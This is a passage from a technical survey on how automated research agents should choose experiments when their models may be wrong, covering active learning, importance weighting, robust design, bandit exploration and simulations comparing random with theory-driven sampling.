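Those 40 measurements at ±0.58 would give the agent a much better line but no sign that a line is the wrong shape. In *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?*, De Boi and Van Soom (2026) study when a set of measurements could reveal such an error. Every model implies relations among its predictions. For example, if a straight line is evaluated at three equally spaced points, the middle value must equal the average of the outer two. Measurements at only two points provide no such relation to check, so an agent can repeat them forever without learning anything about curvature. Testing a line against a parabola takes at least three distinct points, and testing a polynomial of degree q against one of degree q + 1 takes at least q + 2.

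The comparison is between a design with all 40 measurements at the two ends and one that moves four of them to the centre. The table lists the second design with the other three and leaves out noise. Each error is the size of a typical miss.

| Where the 40 measurements go | Fitted line | Perceived error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at each end | y = 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Uniformly at random | y ≈ 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
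| 20 at each of −0.58 and 0.58 | y = 1/3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 18 at each end, 4 in the centre | y = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The last design fits a poor line but gives clear evidence of curvature. It has almost exactly the same power to detect curvature as 40 random measurements, and it keeps nine-tenths of the advantage, measured by m, that measuring only at the ends has for estimating a slope. An agent that suspects curvature should therefore measure at the centre, because random sampling would waste measurements.

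An agent can target only the flaws it already suspects in its model. De Boi and Van Soom also simulated a search for a narrow bump in a smooth curve. Choosing the next measurement to reveal that bump raised the chance of detecting it from 0.48 to 0.72, while choosing the point where the model was most uncertain raised it only to 0.51. But the better rule requires the agent to say in advance where the bump would be. If an unsuspected bump lay between 0.3 and 0.6, the design with four central measurements would miss it, while at least one of 40 random draws would land in that stretch more than 99 percent of the time. An evenly spaced grid would also sample that stretch.

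### How wrong the model has to be

Sloman and colleagues simulated adaptive experiments to see when they do worse than random ones. In the main test, the true function was a parabola and the possible measurements ran from 0 to 100. In each of 1,000 runs, the learner took 100 measurements, choosing each by expected information gain. When the learner fitted a parabola or a cubic, its predictions improved faster than with random sampling, though both methods ended at the same level. When it fitted a straight line, it ended with worse predictions than random sampling gave. A model family larger than necessary, such as the cubics, did no such damage because it still contained the true function.

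The penalty also grew with the distance between the truth and the best available model. A learner whose model is only slightly wrong may therefore lose little by choosing its own data, and the savings may outweigh that loss.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated study in which people accepted or refused gambles drawn from a set of 200. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. For simulated people who behaved that way, choosing gambles adaptively was faster and just as accurate in the end. For those who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, it gave systematically worse predictions. Psychologists often interpret the fitted parameters as traits, such as a taste for risk, so biased parameters could lead to wrong conclusions about a person.

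Sloman and colleagues found that the penalty in the straight-line simulation disappeared when they made the learner assume about ten times as much noise as there was. When they kept the original experiments and changed only the noise assumption, the penalty shrank almost as much. The improvement therefore came from vaguer predictions, not better experiments. The learner's score depended on the probability it had given to each new result, so a miss lowered the score less when the prediction was vague. Assuming more noise can help an overconfident agent, but it doesn't bring the agent any closer to the parabola. They also recommend adding more exploratory trials, but didn't test how many.

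### Correcting for the selection afterwards

An agent that knows the probability with which it chose each experiment can correct for its choices by importance weighting, which weights each result by the inverse of that probability. Results from areas the agent rarely sampled therefore count more. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that this works because the agent can tell from the known probabilities exactly how skewed its sample is.

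In the temperature example, the hidden band takes up 5 percent of the range. If the agent picks temperatures by a lottery that gives the band only a 1 percent chance on each draw, a result from the band gets a weight of 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a result from anywhere else gets 0.95/0.99 = 0.96. Averaged over many campaigns, the weighted squared error of the agent's curve equals its true squared error, a typical miss of 8.7 points. A single campaign can be far off, because there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 experiments lands in the band, and the agent would then estimate a miss of about 2 points. With two draws in the band, it would estimate about 12.

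If the lottery gave the band no chance, the weight would be 0.05/0 and the correction would fail. An agent that always runs the highest-scoring experiment has this problem, because it gives every other experiment a selection probability of zero. It has to choose partly at random before it can correct for the rest.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) built a learning algorithm on these weights in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. The learner looks at examples as they arrive and tosses a biased coin to decide whether to ask for each answer. By controlling how much the weighted estimates vary, they proved limits on how many answers the learner needs, even when no model in the family fits the data perfectly, a case that earlier algorithms often handled poorly.

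Most applications choose from a fixed pool of examples rather than a stream of arriving ones, and *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that corrections are harder to derive for pools. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives suitable weights. Removing the bias with them helped linear regression but was useless or even harmful when training neural networks. In a very flexible network, each data point mostly changes the predictions near it, so a lopsided sample does less damage elsewhere. In a short equation like the agent's bell curve, a result at 62 °C changes the prediction at every temperature. Agents that look for compact theories are therefore closer to linear regression, where the correction helps.

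Even perfect weights have a modest effect in the straight-line example, because they would lead the agent to the best line, y = 1/3, which still misses by 0.30. Tang and colleagues divide the actual error into three parts. The first is the error of the best model in the family, which no data can reduce. The second is the distance between that model and the one the learner arrived at. The third measures whether those two errors tend to point the same way. For the agent that measured only at the ends, the parts are 4/45, 4/9 and 0, which add up to 8/15.

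The third part always vanishes in linear regression. Masashi Sugiyama studied that case in 2005, using importance-weighted fitting to choose measurements for linear models that are somewhat wrong. Tang and colleagues show that the third part can be positive or negative in nonlinear models. An unrepresentative sample can then sometimes improve the predictions, because the learner's error partly cancels the model's error.

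Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the actual error. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio between how often an experiment occurs in the range of interest and how often the learner chooses it. Without a random reserve, this ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the agent draws a tenth of its experiments at random from the distribution of interest, the ratio cannot exceed 10, however it chooses the rest.

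The theorem is less useful for calculating an actual limit on the error. It assumes that the learner picks the best-fitting model from a finite list. For 1,000 models, results between −1 and 1, and 100 measurements, the term that depends on the amount of data is at least 4.2 at 95 percent confidence. The largest possible squared error here is 4, so the limit rules out very little. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but an agent with 100 experiments cannot use it to decide how large its reserve should be.

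### Experiments that allow for a wrong model

Statisticians have recently tried to build the possibility of a wrong model into expected information gain. Abdulsamad and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which the truth is the least helpful one within a fixed distance of the experimenter's model. In their solution, the experimenter raises the probability of each result to a power α between 0 and 1, which changes both the choice of experiments and the learning from them. With an α of 0.1, a measurement counts as a tenth of the usual evidence.

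In their simulations, the standard calculation overstated the information gained. Its gains were larger than those from the cautious calculation, but its ranges contained the true parameters much less often than they should have. They then compared optimal with random experiments on a straight-line problem. With ordinary updating, the error in the estimated parameters was 0.26 for optimal experiments and 0.68 for random ones. With α at 0.056, the errors were 0.25 and 0.46. In a simulated comparison of two groups, optimal and random experiments performed almost equally under ordinary updating, at 0.106 and 0.109, and both improved with a smaller α.

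Optimal experiments did better in the straight-line test even though the model was wrong about the noise, with extreme errors more common than the experimenter believed. Unlike in the parabola example, the true relationship was a straight line, so the ends of the range were still the best places to measure it.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, deal with a similar error. They replace the model's probabilities with a loss function that discounts results far from what the model predicts, and use it to choose experiments too. They tested the method on four problems, with contaminated data and with a wrong assumption about noise. In a simulated drug study with five experiments, where each result had a 50 percent chance of being an outlier, their method often predicted best. When the model was right, it did worse than the standard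 method because it learned more slowly. In a search for two signal sources with 30 experiments, it did better than the standard method when there were outliers, but the standard method did well when only the noise assumption was slightly wrong.

This remedy could do harm in the case of the agent with the two bell curves. One version of the loss gives a result a weight of 1/√(1 + d²/s²), where d is its distance from the prediction and s sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. If s is 2 points, a yield of 38 percent where the curve predicted almost nothing gets a weight of about 0.05, compared with 1 for a result that matches. The method would treat the agent's most important discovery as a probable mistake. An outlier and a second peak look the same in a single measurement, but the agent can tell them apart by repeating the experiment, since a second peak will appear again.

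Tang and colleagues designed a method for models of the wrong shape. They multiply expected information gain by a score for how closely the chosen experiments resemble the range of interest. They also favour experiments where the current model disagrees with a second model, trained to fit the same data but differ from the first. In one test, they fitted a line to a parabola with ten measurements. Both the full method and a version without the second model predicted better than pure information gain or random choice. But when Barlas and colleagues ran the full method on their drug study with outliers and wrong noise, it did so much worse than the other methods that they left it out of the main plot. A method that helps with one kind of wrong model can fail badly on another, and the agent usually doesn't know which kind it has.

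Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, make a related criticism of several earlier remedies that use a more realistic model alongside the one being fitted. They call these a partial solution at best, because the modeller has to be able to produce the better model.

### An agent that can change its model

Nearly all these results assume that the family of models is fixed before the first experiment. Tang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that experiments are drawn independently from a single distribution that gives every experiment some chance of selection. An automated research agent, however, can write a new equation partway through, and its later choices depend on its earlier results.

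This freedom changes how useful the data are. An agent with 40 random measurements of the parabola sees its line miss by about 0.31, three times the measurement error, with the data above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. If it adds a squared term, it can estimate the curvature as 1, give or take 0.05, without running new experiments. An agent with 20 measurements at each end sees misses of 0.1, exactly as it expected, so it has no reason to try a different equation. The first agent's perceived error is higher, but it can use that error to improve its model. If it could never change its model, the error would only show how badly the line fits.

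Expected information gain does not directly reward such a discovery, because its entropy terms cover only the models the agent has already written. One solution is to add a flexible component to the model, such as a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model of smooth curves that becomes less certain far from the data. The most informative experiments then tend to lie in untested gaps, so maximizing information gain leads to something close to space-filling. Another solution is to keep rebuilding a varied set of rival models and choose experiments that distinguish between them, as *ATLAS* does (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026).

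An agent that invents models also needs more data, because the more equations it can try, the more likely it is that one of them fits by luck. In the theorem, the number of measurements needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so going from 1,000 models to a million requires about 70 percent more data. An agent that writes equations after seeing the results has no fixed list of models, but one could count every equation it might have written. If an equation takes up to 200 bits to write down, the agent needs about 14 times as much data as it would for 1,000 models. The agent can avoid this increase by fixing its equation before it draws new measurements, because it is then testing only one model.

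## What bandit theory shows about exploring and settling too early

An agent that skips all experiments that look unpromising under its theory never learns whether the theory was wrong about them. Mathematicians have studied this difficulty most thoroughly in a simplified form, the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name refers to a slot machine with several arms. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a worthier example, where there are several treatments of unknown value and a long line of patients. Exploration means choosing an option to learn about it, even though another currently looks better.

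### Giving up on the better option

Suppose an agent has two options. It knows that the first succeeds half the time, but it doesn't know that the second succeeds 60 percent of the time. It tries the second option twice, then always takes whichever option has the higher estimated success rate.

There is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both trials of the second option fail. The agent then estimates that option's success rate as zero and chooses the first option from then on, so it never corrects the estimate. Each later choice yields 0.1 fewer successes, on average, than the second option would.

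That 16 percent is a minimum, because an agent that keeps updating its estimate can also give up later, as soon as the second option's failures outnumber its successes. If the first two trials split, as they do in 48 percent of runs, the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 2/3. If both succeed (36 percent of runs), the chance is 8/27. In the long run the agent abandons the better option in about 59 percent of runs (0.16 + 0.48 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 8/27), even if it breaks ties in that option's favour.

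Overestimates correct themselves. If the second option succeeded only 40 percent of the time but started with two lucky successes, the agent would keep choosing it until the failures brought its estimate down. The lasting errors are therefore underestimates. A research agent that drops a family of catalysts after two bad batches may be underestimating it, and will collect no data that could correct the error.

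Economists call this incomplete learning, and it can happen even to a perfectly rational agent. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) modeled a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price as a player facing a bandit whose arms are a few possible prices. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand.

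The two-option example shows why. Suppose the agent starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the second option, and values each success at 90 percent of one a step earlier. After two failures, its expected success rate for that option is 25 percent, so by trying it again the agent would give up an average of 0.25 successes compared with choosing the first option. Even if that one try revealed the exact rate, the agent would gain only 0.016 successes per later choice on average, because a rate above one half is now unlikely. With the discount, those gains add up to 0.14 successes, which is less than the 0.25 given up. The agent is therefore right to stop, given what it knows, but in this case it stays wrong about the option forever. An agent that discounts the future less would try for longer, but any discounting leaves some chance of giving up too early.

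### What exploration costs

Regret is the standard measure of the cost of not knowing the best option. It is the payoff an agent would have collected on average by always choosing the best option, minus what it did collect on average. If option j is worse than the best by Δ_j, and the agent chooses it T_j(n) times in n choices, then

regret = Σ Δ_j E[T_j(n)]

where E is the average over possible runs. Once the agent in the example has given up on the better option, its regret grows by 0.1 at every choice.

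Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on regret. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of n whatever the payoffs are, then in the long run the rule must choose each inferior option at least about ln n / I times. For options that either succeed or fail, I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), where p is the inferior option's success rate and q is the best one's.

The logarithm comes from the risk of a misleading run of results. If an option were slightly better than the apparent best, the chance that m trials would still make it look as bad as p is roughly e^(−mI). The rule has to do well in that case too, so it must keep testing the option until this chance falls to about 1/n, which takes ln n / I trials.

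If the two success rates are 50 and 60 percent and the agent knows neither, I is 0.0204. Over a million choices, the agent has to take the worse option about 677 times, which means about 68 fewer successes than if it had always taken the better one. However, the formula describes only long runs. For 100 choices it gives 226 choices of the worse option, which is impossible, so it can't be applied to a campaign of 100 experiments. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that, for any fixed number of choices, every rule has some pair of options on which it does hardly better than guessing. This happens, for example, when the options are too similar to tell apart in that many trials, although guessing between them then loses few successes.

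### Blind and directed exploration

The bandit rule closest to a random reserve is ε-greedy. The agent takes the option with the best record, except in a share ε of its choices, which it makes at random. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out that a constant share makes regret grow in proportion to time. With a 10 percent share and success rates of 50 and 60 percent, half the random choices fall on the worse option, so the agent loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.005 successes per choice. Over a million choices the loss is 5,000 successes, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 68. Most of those random choices test a question the agent has already settled. Over 1,000 choices, though, the loss is only five successes, so this is a weak objection to a reserve in a short campaign.

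The agent can avoid the growing loss by exploring less as it learns. Robbins's earlier rule had the agent try each option at fixed times that grew further apart. Auer and colleagues instead made the random share fall in inverse proportion to the number of choices made, and proved that regret then grows only logarithmically. To use their rule, the agent must know the smallest gap between the best option and any other. With two options and a gap of 0.1, their guarantee requires the agent to choose entirely at random about 1,000 times. The random share then falls to 10 percent by the 10,000th choice and 0.1 percent by the millionth. Over a million choices, the random ones lose about 400 successes instead of 5,000. An agent with 100 experiments would choose all of them at random.

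Other methods direct exploration towards options that might still be the best. The rule UCB1, which Auer and colleagues also analysed, gives each option a score of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the total number of choices and n_j the number of times the agent has tried option j. The second term is a margin for error, so the score is an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate that the true average is unlikely to exceed. The agent takes the option with the highest score. In the two-option example, the unknown option has a score of 0.83 after two failures, which beats the known 0.5, so the agent tries it again. Only after 27 failures in a row would it switch, and since ln n keeps growing, it would return to the unknown option within a few choices.

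Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does use chance. The agent draws a random success rate for each option from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. Starting from equal belief in every rate, two failures leave a 12.5 percent probability that the unknown option succeeds more than half the time, so the agent tries it again with that probability. After ten failures, the probability is about 0.05 percent. Thompson sampling spends few trials on options that the evidence has nearly ruled out, while reserving a constant share of trials for random choices keeps testing them as often as before.

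Blind exploration did better in simulations than these differences suggest. Auer and colleagues compared the methods on seven problems with two or ten options, over 100,000 choices. A well-tuned ε-greedy rule that made a shrinking share of its choices at random was almost always best. But they tuned it separately for each problem and gave it the true gap between the options, and its performance fell quickly when the tuning was off. It also did worse on some problems with ten options, because it explored bad options as often as nearly good ones. A refined version of UCB1 usually did about as well without such tuning.

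Directed methods rely on an estimate of how uncertain each option is. That estimate is easy to get in a plain bandit problem because the agent judges each option by its own record, so an untried option is always uncertain. The agent in the temperature example instead judges 105 °C by curves it fitted to measurements at other temperatures, and both curves predict with high confidence that the yield there is almost zero. Even if the yield at 105 °C were 90 percent instead of 38, neither Thompson sampling from those curves nor an upper confidence bound calculated from them would lead the agent to try it, but a random draw could.

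### When only the final answer counts

Regret counts the loss from every poor option the agent tries. This makes sense for a doctor treating patients with a severe disease, but less for a researcher, who loses only the cost of the experiment when a test reaction gives a low yield. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with a company that tests several formulas for a skin cream and cares about the quality of the one it finally sells. They call the gap between the final choice and the best option simple regret, to distinguish it from the cumulative regret that builds up during testing.

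Getting the most successes during the trials conflicts with identifying the better option. Suppose an agent has 1,000 trials to compare an option that succeeds 60 percent of the time with one that succeeds 50 percent of the time. If it splits the trials evenly, it gets on average 50 fewer successes than if it had always used the better option, but it names the wrong option in fewer than 0.1 percent of runs. If it gives the better option 950 trials and the other 50, it gets only five fewer successes but names the wrong one in about 8 percent of runs, because 50 trials give only a rough estimate of the other option's success rate.

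Bubeck and colleagues proved a general form of this conflict for three or more options. The lower a method keeps its cumulative regret across all problems, the higher its simple regret must be on some of them. If cumulative regret grows logarithmically, as it does for upper confidence bounds, simple regret can shrink no faster than an inverse power of the number of trials, whereas it shrinks exponentially with equal sampling.

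Equal sampling has an advantage only in long runs. In simulations with 20 options, Bubeck and colleagues found that upper confidence bounds gave better final choices at moderate numbers of trials, because equal sampling wastes trials on clearly bad options. They did not see equal sampling overtake in the range they plotted, because both methods' errors became too small to measure before that point. Their version of equal sampling also takes the options in turn, without randomness, so its advantage is better evidence for even coverage than for random choice.

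Equal sampling isn't the best method for pure exploration either. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes *Successive Rejects*, which drops the worst-looking option after each phase of trials. Suppose the best of 20 options succeeds 60 percent of the time, one succeeds 50 percent, and the other 18 succeed 10 percent. Ignoring constant factors, Successive Rejects would need about a quarter as many trials as equal sampling to reach the same reliability. Equal sampling is easier to justify if the agent wants to predict every option's payoff instead of finding the best, because it minimises the average squared error when the options are unrelated and equally noisy.

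Bubeck and colleagues also considered options that form a continuum, such as a range of temperatures, where no agent can try them all. They assumed only that the average payoff varies continuously across the options. Their method repeatedly draws a new option at random and then tries every option drawn so far once. New random draws make up 13 of the first 100 trials and 140 of the first 10,000. The simple regret shrinks to zero because the draws eventually land close to the best option. This is perhaps the closest bandit theory comes to proving that a shrinking random reserve works. The proof needs a distribution that gives every region some chance of being drawn, but a fixed sequence of points that gradually fills the range would also reach every region. The proof also doesn't guarantee anything about what 13 draws will find.

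### When the world supplies the variety

Some agents can learn the best choices without exploring deliberately. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) studied problems in which the agent sees some facts about each case before it chooses. For instance, a doctor knows a patient's age and weight before picking one of two treatments. The benefit of each treatment is a weighted sum of those facts, but the doctor doesn't know the weights. A greedy doctor always gives the treatment that looks better for that patient, but still learns because patients differ and each treatment keeps going to new kinds of people. Bastani and colleagues proved that if patients are varied enough, the greedy doctor's regret grows at the best possible rate.

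Their condition, covariate diversity, requires that for every vector u

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

where X lists the facts about a patient, 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a dividing line, and λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue, measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least. However the current estimates divide the patients, those on each side must still vary in every direction. The condition fails if one treatment could come to look worse for every patient, because nobody would then receive it. The two-option example has this problem.

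The condition seems common in practice, or at least greedy choice often works. Bastani and colleagues cite a later test of bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets from fields such as medicine and language, in which the greedy method beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400. They also note that when a seller faces the same market every day, greedy pricing can settle permanently on a poor price.

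Bastani and colleagues proposed Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts by always choosing the treatment that looks best and runs a statistical test on whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If any treatment has not been given to a varied enough set of patients, the algorithm begins to explore. Its regret grows at the slowest possible rate even when the patients are not diverse, and on average it explores less than standard methods. A research agent could use a similar trigger and start running its reserved random experiments only when its recent experiments are too much alike.

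The result is evidence both for and against a random reserve. The greedy doctor does well because patients arrive at random from a wide population, which provides random sampling without deliberate exploration. A laboratory that receives samples from many customers might have the same advantage, but the agent in the temperature example has to choose its own temperatures. The proofs also assume that the model is right. If benefit really is a weighted sum, each patient provides information about all the others, so even slight variety helps. But varying the temperature by a degree or two around 62 °C would not reveal a second peak at 105 °C.

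### Exploring with a wrong model

If a linear model can be wrong by up to ε, guarantees for contextual bandits usually include a loss proportional to ε at every choice. Further exploration doesn't remove this loss, because the agent cannot reliably rank options that differ by less than the model's error.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study what an agent with a wrong model eventually believes. They define an equilibrium in which the agent's choices are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest fit its model allows to the data those choices produce. They prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

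In one of their examples, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, with random variation of about 1. The seller believes that sales follow a line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, which the seller has ruled out. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 3.33. Under that belief both prices bring in 66.7, so the seller has no reason to drop either. In fact the low price brings in 68 and the high one 20. The seller never learns this, even though each time it charges 10 it sells 2 units where it expected nearly 7, an error almost five times the random variation.

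The seller's belief stays wrong even though it keeps trying both prices. A random reserve would improve the belief but not correct it. If the seller chose between the two prices at random in 10 percent of periods, it would charge 10 in at least 5 percent of all periods. The best-fitting line would then correctly imply that the low price earns more, and the typical error across the two prices would fall from 3.3 units to 2.5. Charging each price half the time would reduce the error to 2, and only a wider range for a and b could eliminate it. The reserve would lower the seller's income from 66.7 to 65.6 per period, because the seller already charged the better price most of the time.

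Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, found a case where willingness to explore makes things worse. A seller can set a low, middle or high price and thinks one of two demand curves must be right. Under the first, the high price earns 1 and the low price loses 3, and under the second these payoffs are swapped. The middle price earns 0 under both, so charging it can't show which is right. In reality neither curve is right, and the high and low prices each lose 1.3 while the middle price loses 0.3.

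Suppose the seller believes the first curve and charges the high price. It loses 1.3, which is closer to the loss of 3 that the second curve predicts than to the gain of 1 that it expected. It therefore comes to believe the second curve and switches to the low price. Its losses there shift its belief back to the first curve, and it returns to the high price. An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price, which is the best one. A patient seller keeps switching between the extremes forever because it believes it is about to learn something valuable, and it loses an extra 1 per period.

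Fudenberg and colleagues considered the objection that the seller would notice it was going in circles and reconsider. They answer that random variation could produce any sequence of results, so none strictly contradicts the seller's model. Their analysis can also describe what happens before the seller tests its model and rejects it. An automated research agent likewise needs a rule for when repeated surprises should lead it to write a new equation.

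A wrong model doesn't always trap an agent permanently. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, proved that an agent can settle permanently on an action only if that action is best under every explanation that ties for the best fit to the resulting data. If one of the tied explanations favours a different action, the agent eventually leaves. In the temperature example, no tied explanation favours a different action, because the agent considers only single-peaked curves.

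### Learning traps in people

People fall into similar traps in the laboratory. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) asked people to approach or avoid a series of bees, some rewarding and some harmful. A bee was harmful only if it had a particular combination of two features, and people saw the outcome only when they approached. About 20 percent learned the correct rule. About 45 percent used a simpler rule based on one feature, such as avoiding every bee with a certain pattern, and so missed many rewarding bees. Their rule never led to a bad outcome, and they were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. When people saw every bee's outcome, whether or not they approached, most learned the correct rule.

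The trap is hard to prevent. Rich and Gureckis tried giving individual bees unique features, making outcomes less predictable and hiding some of the features, but none of these changes reduced it, and in some versions people learned less overall. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies with a related task, in which preschool and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure better, although exploring can mean earning fewer rewards along the way.

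These experiments resemble research more closely than slot machines do, because people generalised. Because of a theory, they avoided a whole class of bees, including bees they had never met, much as the agent avoids every temperature above 95 °C. A random reserve should work well against such a broad error. If the four combinations of the two features are equally common, half of the bees that a one-feature rule avoids are rewarding, so five forced approaches to avoided bees would turn up at least one rewarding bee 97 percent of the time. The person would still have to give up the simple rule instead of treating that bee as an exception.

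### Where research differs from a bandit problem

A bandit problem begins with a list of options. A research agent's list leaves out any variable it hasn't thought of, and even a complete list may be far too long to test. Ten variables with ten settings each give ten billion experiments, so an agent that judged each experiment only by that experiment's past results would learn almost nothing from 100 trials. It needs a theory to predict most results, which is why it can be confident about experiments it has never run.

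In a plain bandit problem, an agent's worst error is a bad estimate for some options, which further trials of those options will correct, but a theory can have the wrong form. When a random draw at 105 °C returns 38 percent, a bandit agent would simply raise its estimate for that temperature. An agent that fits a single peak has to fit this point together with all its others, so it either stretches the curve and fits worse near 62 °C, or barely changes the curve and leaves a large error at 105 °C.

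Payoffs are also harder to define in research. A slot machine pays out immediately, so the agent can score each choice as it goes. But the measurement at 105 °C may look like a failed experiment until the agent considers a second peak, when it becomes the most valuable result of the campaign.

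## Simulations that compare random and theory-driven experiments

In a simulation, the researcher decides what is true and can therefore measure both a theory's perceived error and its actual error. The researcher can also rerun a campaign thousands of times, changing only the rule for choosing experiments. Several teams have done this, with conflicting results. In two studies, agents that chose experiments at random usually learned at least as much as theory-driven agents. In a third, theory-driven agents needed five to ten times fewer experiments than random ones.

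### A community of simulated scientists

The best-known case for choosing experiments at random is *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, a 2022 preprint by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman. They published a revised version in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026. In their simulation, a group of 5 or 10 agents collects 300 observations of an invented world.

The simulated world is a mixture of Gaussians, or several clouds of points in a space with several dimensions. For example, each point could be a member of an unknown alien species, described by its height, weight, brain size and memory, and each cloud could be a type of alien. In one type, taller aliens may also be heavier, while in another, height and weight are unrelated. To run an experiment, an agent fixes one property, such as a height of two metres, and the program returns an alien of that height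 with its other properties drawn from the true distribution.

Each agent's theory is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses an observation through a narrow middle layer and then approximately rebuilds it. That layer is too small to copy everything, so the network has to use regularities, such as the link between height and weight. The network's error is the distance between the rebuilt observation and the original. Perceived error is this distance measured on data the group collected, and actual error is the distance measured on a representative sample of the whole world.

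Dubova and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing experiments. A random agent picks each new observation at random, and a novelty-seeking agent looks for one very different from those it has. The theory-driven agents start from an observation they already have and sample close to it. A confirming agent tends to start from an observation that its theory reconstructs well, and a falsifying agent from one that its theory reconstructs badly. For example, if a falsifying agent's theory does badly on a two-metre alien, it looks for another alien about that tall. A disagreement-driven agent starts from an observation on which its theory and a colleague's differ. Two hybrid rules combine disagreement with confirmation or with falsification.

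In the first experiment's 9,060 runs, the researchers varied the number of clouds and dimensions, the group size, how many properties an agent could measure, how elaborate its theory could be and how agents shared their results. They then used a regression to separate the effect of the choice rule from the effects of these factors. The table gives each rule's error compared with random choice, so a negative number means a smaller error.

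| How agents chose experiments | Perceived error, compared with random | Actual error, compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

These numbers are in the simulation's own units and do not convert to percentages. Confirming agents had the lowest perceived error and the highest actual error. All five theory-driven rules made agents appear to do better than random choice did, but left them with worse theories. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95 percent interval for confirmation's extra actual error runs from 1,115 to 1,342.

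Dubova and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data the agents collected. Theory-driven agents collected observations that were less varied or less typical of the world, and these observations were easier to fit. Novelty-seeking agents collected varied data, but too much of it came from unusual parts of the world.

The measure of success also favours random choice, because the researchers tested theories on a representative sample of the world, and random agents collect data that resemble such a sample. This test is fair for an agent that has to predict everything, but it would be a poor one for an agent looking for the alien with the best memory.

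### Theory-driven agents that already had a random share

Like every agent except the random ones, the theory-driven agents began with 10 randomly collected observations and then made 10 percent of their later choices at random. They still ended up with worse theories than agents that chose everything at random.

This result is evidence against the idea that adding any small amount of random experimentation will fix a theory-driven agent. It is weaker evidence about whether the random experiments helped, because every theory-driven agent in this experiment had the same amount of randomness. The agents also made little use of their random observations. They trained on random and chosen observations together and judged themselves by their fit to the whole set, so the random ones never served as a separate test of the theory.

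Overfitting, in which a theory matches the quirks of its data too closely, might also produce a gap between perceived and actual error. Dubova and colleagues checked whether groups with the best fit to their own data tended to have worse theories. They found instead that, across runs, low perceived error went with low actual error (Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.35). Part of this link probably arises because a simple world makes both errors small. Even so, the finding suggests that perceived error can be useful for comparing groups that choose data the same way, although it is misleading when they choose differently.

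The theory-driven rules did no better than random choice in a second experiment, which limited how many observations the agents could collect, or in a third, which gave them well-developed theories. These results count against the possible objection that targeted experiments matter most when data are scarce or the theory is already good. In the first experiment, too, random choice was best or tied for best after 50 observations and at every later check up to 300.

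In the fifth of the published article's five experiments, agents that followed disagreement did not appear the most successful by their own assessment. The illusion of success is therefore common in this model but not universal. In the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the article, Dubova also says it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

### Noise and empty space

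Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman acknowledge several limits of their simulations. Their agents measured without error. The space of possible experiments had fixed bounds, and the researchers had already chosen its dimensions. The objection in *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* applies here. The simulations also included no worlds where most of the space holds no pattern, and none where one equation holds everywhere, as a physical law does.

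*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) describes a later model, in which sparse patches of regularity lie in a space otherwise filled with uniform noise. In 2,301 runs, groups of 20 to 200 agents shared 2,500 experiments on worlds with three to eight dimensions. The agents mostly sampled where their theories had already done well, and some copied parts of their colleagues' theories.

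Agents overrated their theories in this model too. As the number of dimensions grew, perceived success stayed about the same while actual success fell. The gap also appeared in the 268 runs where agents exchanged nothing, so copying was not its only cause. Louis and Dubova tested each theory only in the region that its community studied, so the scores did not penalize specialists for ignoring the rest of the world.

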